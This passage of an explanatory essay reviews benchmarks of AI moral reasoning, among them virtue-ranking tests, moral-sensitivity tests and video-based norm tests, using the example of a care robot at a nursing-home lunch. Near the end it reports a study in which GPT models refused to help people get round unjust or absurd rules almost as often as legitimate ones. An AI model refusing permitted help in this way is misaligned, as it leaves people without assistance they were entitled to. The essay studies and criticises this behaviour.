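"Marking" is an average F1 score, which penalises a model both for missing a label and for using it wrongly. The best of the 18 models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored about 52 for marking and 83 for writing, and lost 5.6 points for its errors, for an overall score of 62. The arguments it wrote passed 97 per cent of the time when it applied a precept, but 70 per cent when it derived one. The other models also did worse at deriving precepts than applying them.

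These figures are approximate, because the small model that graded the arguments agreed with the human judges on only 75 per cent of test items. Galatolo and colleagues also tested only open models and left out those trained to reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. The gap between the two steps is more interesting, since checking whether a butter knife satisfies "she should eat unhurt" is fairly easy once somebody has said that care requires this today.

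Every item in the benchmark presents a written moral problem, and Galatolo and colleagues assume that models can recognise the relevant actions and their consequences. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a robot at lunch would notice that something is wrong, as the carer does on looking up from the cutlery drawer.

In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave nine families of language models seven everyday dilemmas, each with five possible responses to rank from most to least ethical. In one, a colleague has made a mistake in a spreadsheet and asks you not to mention it, and the responses range from reporting it immediately to leaving it alone. For each dilemma, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos also ranked the responses by how well each expressed practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. They kept a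 ranking only if more than 100 people had assessed it and at least 95 per cent had agreed with it.

To compare a model's ranking with, say, the courage ranking, the program gives the responses 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in each, multiplies the two numbers for every response and adds up the products. The total, *A*, is 55 if the rankings are identical and 35 if one is the reverse of the other. The score is then

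> 100 × (*A* − 35) / 20

The models averaged 90.4 for practical wisdom, ranging only from 87.4 to 93.4, while a random ranking would get 50 on average. Their rankings were also fairly stable, since two runs of the same model put a given pair of responses in the same order about nine times in ten.

Courage and temperance scores varied more, and models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. Claude scored 83.1 for courage and 72.6 for temperance, while GPT scored 76.3 and 82.3. This may reflect only that some models tend to favor speaking up and others waiting, since a ranking that puts immediate disclosure first will usually score higher on courage and lower on temperance. Aristotle would have found uneven scores like these odd, because he thought that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos don't claim that the models have virtues.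 They also acknowledge that people saw the proposed rankings before giving their own opinion, and so may have agreed with them too readily.

A high score for practical wisdom therefore means that a model recognises the sensible option in a list. If the five responses to Mrs Keane included giving everybody a butter knife, a current model would very probably rank it first. But whoever wrote the list would already have thought of that option, as the carer did, and a robot that was good only at ranking would need somebody else to come up with the options.

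### Telling competence from imitation

The Google DeepMind proposal addresses a problem that affects both tests, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Language models have been trained on most of the moral puzzles that philosophers have published, along with the commentary, so a good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of understanding. The researchers want new cases that are likely to elicit a familiar but wrong response. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

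Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary each case systematically. The answer should change if a lie to one's spouse turns out to be part of planning a surprise party, but not if the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Testers should also change the wording and format, because researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. A third difficulty is that moral norms differ between cultures, so Haas and colleagues suggest developing tests for particular cultures rather than a better universal test.

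The method would suit Mrs Keane's case. A tester could change fish to lamb chops, steady hands to shaking ones, and the tablecloth from white to blue. A competent robot should respond to the first two changes and ignore the third. Unlike asking the robot for its reasons, this doesn't depend on its reasoning trace being faithful. However, the proposal is a plan and includes no scores. It also has the same gap as the other tests if testers make the changes in a written description, because mentioning shaking hands already draws attention to them.

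### Finding the problem first

Some researchers have tried to close this gap by hiding the morally important features of a case among irrelevant ones. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) first compared six language models with members of the public on 12 published dilemmas, with hundreds of assessors judging which answers were better. The models did as well as people or better. The study then used 12 new cases, written without morally loaded words and with plenty of irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying the morally important features. By the study's estimates, assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time, down from 53 per cent on the published dilemmas.

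The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. But this was true in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the change.

A year later, the same group reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. Each model listed the morally relevant features both times, and the researchers measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. The average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases would score about 0.61. A much smaller model often scored close to 0.61, so the measure can detect failure.

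The result suggests that noise no longer disrupts good models' answers, at least in text. It doesn't establish that the models identify everything that matters. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model giving the same vague list every time would look perfectly stable. The averaging could also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model names ten features of Mrs Keane's lunch, then repeats nine of them but omits her shame when noise is added. If the nine score 0.86 and the missing one 0.61, the average is still 0.835.

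A robot also has to find the features in what it sees. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can interpret images. Given about five seconds of video filmed from someone's point of view, each model had to propose what that person should do next, without a list of options. The researchers scored each model's actions, the visible facts it relied on and the links between them against human annotations of 190 clips. They multiplied the three scores and took the cube root, so a model could not make up for missing the facts by guessing a good action.

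The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385 out of 1. Models were usually better at describing the scene than at finding the range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the person filming holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player, and a model proposed serving it over the net. The model had recognised the game but missed that the person was handing the shuttlecock to the player.

When three people tried 30 of the clips, their chosen actions matched the annotations with an average score of only 0.257, partly because many next actions are reasonable. The models' low scores therefore don't mean that they usually behave unreasonably, and Li and colleagues use the scores to compare models, not to measure competence. *NoRA* is the closest of these tests to a robot's situation, but the annotators still chose the moment of decision, and each clip came with a request to act. A five-second clip also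 can't show earlier events, such as Mrs Keane cutting her thumb the day before.

All these tests measure what Lazar calls analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, as distinct from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He thinks that models may already have analytical competence for individual cases described in text, and that there is probably no fundamental obstacle to practical competence. One of his group's studies comes closer to testing conduct. It tests whether models will help someone get round a rule that is unjust or absurd, using requests that a program generated from real cases on online forums. GPT models refused nearly as often as they did when the rule deserved respect, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two. A robot that behaved like the GPT models would keep enforcing a ban on knives long after the reason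 for it had gone.

To test whether a robot notices moral problems, a nursing home would have to observe it at lunches where nobody asks it anything and usually nothing is wrong. Actors could play the residents, and occasionally one would stop eating after being slighted. Staff would count the problems the robot missed and its false alarms, which a test with only moral problems cannot reveal.

False alarms would matter a great deal. Suppose something goes wrong at one lunch in 50, and the robot notices 95 per cent of real problems but raises an alarm at 5 per cent of ordinary lunches. Over 1,000 lunches it would catch 19 of the 20 problems and raise 49 false alarms, so only 28 per cent of its calls to the carer would be about a real problem. After a month of this she might stop coming. A good carer rarely has this difficulty, because she can glance over, see that Mrs Keane has put down her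 fork to listen to a joke, and go back to the cutlery.
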